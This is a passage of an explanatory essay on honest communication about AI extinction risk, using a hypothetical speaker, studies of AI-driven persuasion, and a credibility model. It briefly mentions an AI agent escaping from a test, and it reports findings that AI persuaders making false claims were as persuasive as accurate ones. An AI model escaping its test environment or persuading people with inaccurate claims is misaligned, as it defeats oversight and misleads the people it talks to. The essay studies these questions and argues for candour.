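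Soares thinks this kind of suspicion also hurt SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who truly expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual safety reports, so politicians saw the bill as an attempt to protect established companies. A friend who helped draft it drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares admits the evidence fit both views.

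Starting with extinction doesn't prevent such suspicion either. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that in September 2023 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised voluntary rules for American AI companies. A critic who sees extinction talk as a way to avoid regulation will think the warning was used to win support for those voluntary rules.

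### Three openings for a parents' meeting

Suppose an engineer named Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and this worries her more than anything else about AI. A school invites her to give parents a half-hour talk on AI and children. She wants them to sign a letter calling for independent safety testing, and she drafts three openings:

- Child safety: "Teenagers have died by suicide after using chatbots. Tonight I'll explain how these products can harm your children." She plans to bring up extinction after 20 minutes.
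- Extinction: "If AI companies succeed in building what they want to build, your children will not grow up."
- Both: "My greatest fear is that AI will kill everyone. I put the chance at one in five. Many experts put it much lower, and I'll give you their best arguments. I'll start with chatbots and children, because that harm is already here and I think some of the causes are the same."

| Opening | Would it make parents reason worse? | Does it hide her aim? | Would they object to her planning notes? |
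|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Perhaps, if distress about the teenagers makes extinction seem more likely | Yes, for 20 minutes | Many probably would |
| Extinction | Yes, because it presents a 20% chance as a certainty | No | Yes, on learning her real estimate |
| Both | Not if she presents the objections fairly | No | Few would |

The child-safety opening is accurate, and parents have good reason to care about child safety, but they agree to listen to one talk and get another. Anna could fix this by adding, "I should say now that I have a bigger worry, which I'll come to later." The extinction opening makes her subject clear but not how confident she is. She could fix that just as easily by saying how likely she thinks extinction is.

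The opening that covers both sides could also become manipulative if Anna chose objections that were easy to answer. Engagious's tests suggest that people may trust a speaker who admits her claim sounds like science fiction, so a display of candour can be a tactic too. She should use the objections that came closest to changing her own mind.

The tests' results differ most if Anna never mentions extinction. Suppose she talks only about chatbots, and the letter asks only for testing that would protect children. She has hidden her main aim but given the parents good reasons for what they sign. Many wouldn't mind, just as few people mind that a neighbour campaigning for a safer crossing has a child who uses it. They would have a much better reason to object if Anna later told a senator that 60 parents wanted to stop superintelligence.

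### Whether honesty costs persuasive power

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an honest speaker loses less persuasive power than she might fear. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI system that argued against it. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

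| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI gave much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| The AI had instructions to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which were much less persuasive. Telling people the AI's aim made no detectable difference, which is encouraging for speakers who want to be open about theirs. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so openness may still make a speaker moderately less persuasive.

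*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed Britons' opinions on policy more than champion debaters did. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between groups, so another difference between them could explain part of it.

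Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This is evidence against Soares's view that audiences are good at spotting dishonesty, although noticing a false statistic in a text chat is different from sensing that a speaker in the room has another agenda. Anna can rely on facts without losing much influence that evening, but a speaker who makes up facts may be just as persuasive.

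### How far these results apply to the extinction argument

Neither study was about AI risk. Many conspiracy theories concern past events, so an AI system can answer them with records and measurements. The extinction argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and much of the case for it is reasoning rather than facts. The closest thing it has to a record is an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, which Engagious found to be persuasive.

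A chatbot can also respond to each person's reasons, while Anna has to give 60 parents the same talk. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, but the AI had tailored that message to the reader. Simon describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than fixed messages. He also thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and these experiments avoid that problem by paying people to take part.

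The effects on political opinions faded too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. So Anna should not expect one good talk to settle what parents think next year.

Facts that change opinions may also be the wrong facts for getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their own fundraising experiment, the AI explained what a donation would achieve, and people gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than after talking to professional fundraisers. This agrees with the research on fear appeals, so Anna should also say what safety testing would prevent.

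### Stating uncertainty and keeping trust

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, they depend on the speaker to state how sure she is. Someone who is almost certain of extinction should say so, and add that many experts disagree. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial misleads people by asking them to worry "even if the chance is tiny". *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* lists an equivalent phrase among its examples of cowardly statements. A reader adds that people hear such appeals so often that they have learned to ignore them.

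Another reader objected to Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious. If a claim isn't obvious to listeners, they may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may keep their doubts to themselves. The reader prefers to say which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI will matter enormously, and which are harder, such as that it might seize resources from people. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners already believe.

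A speaker who overstates the risk can lose trust years later. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a good or a bad judge of AI risk. If she is a good judge, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is whatever she says it is. If she is a bad judge, it is 1%. The table shows what the listener should think after ten years without a catastrophe.

| Her warning | Chance of no catastrophe if she is a good judge | Chance if she is a bad judge | Listener's new probability that she is a good judge |
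|---|---|---|---|
| "A 10% chance" | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| "A 99% chance" | 1% | 99% | 1% |

The cautious speaker loses almost no credibility, while the other loses nearly all of hers. Real listeners may be less fair, forgetting the number and remembering only that somebody predicted doom, or blaming everyone who gave a warning for the most extreme prediction. A warning that leads governments to prevent a catastrophe can also look like a false alarm afterwards.

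Exaggeration can harm people other than the speaker. Ng argues that overblown fear of nuclear power held the industry back and led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. Someone who thinks AI could cure diseases might expect similar losses from an unnecessary halt to AI development. A speaker who calls for a halt should tell her audience what harm it would do if she is wrong.

If an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to say so, so the person who gave it can only lose credibility as time passes. Anna can partly make up for this by adding predictions that parents can check sooner. For example, she might say that she expects another AI agent to escape from a test within a year, and offer to come back and discuss it if none does.
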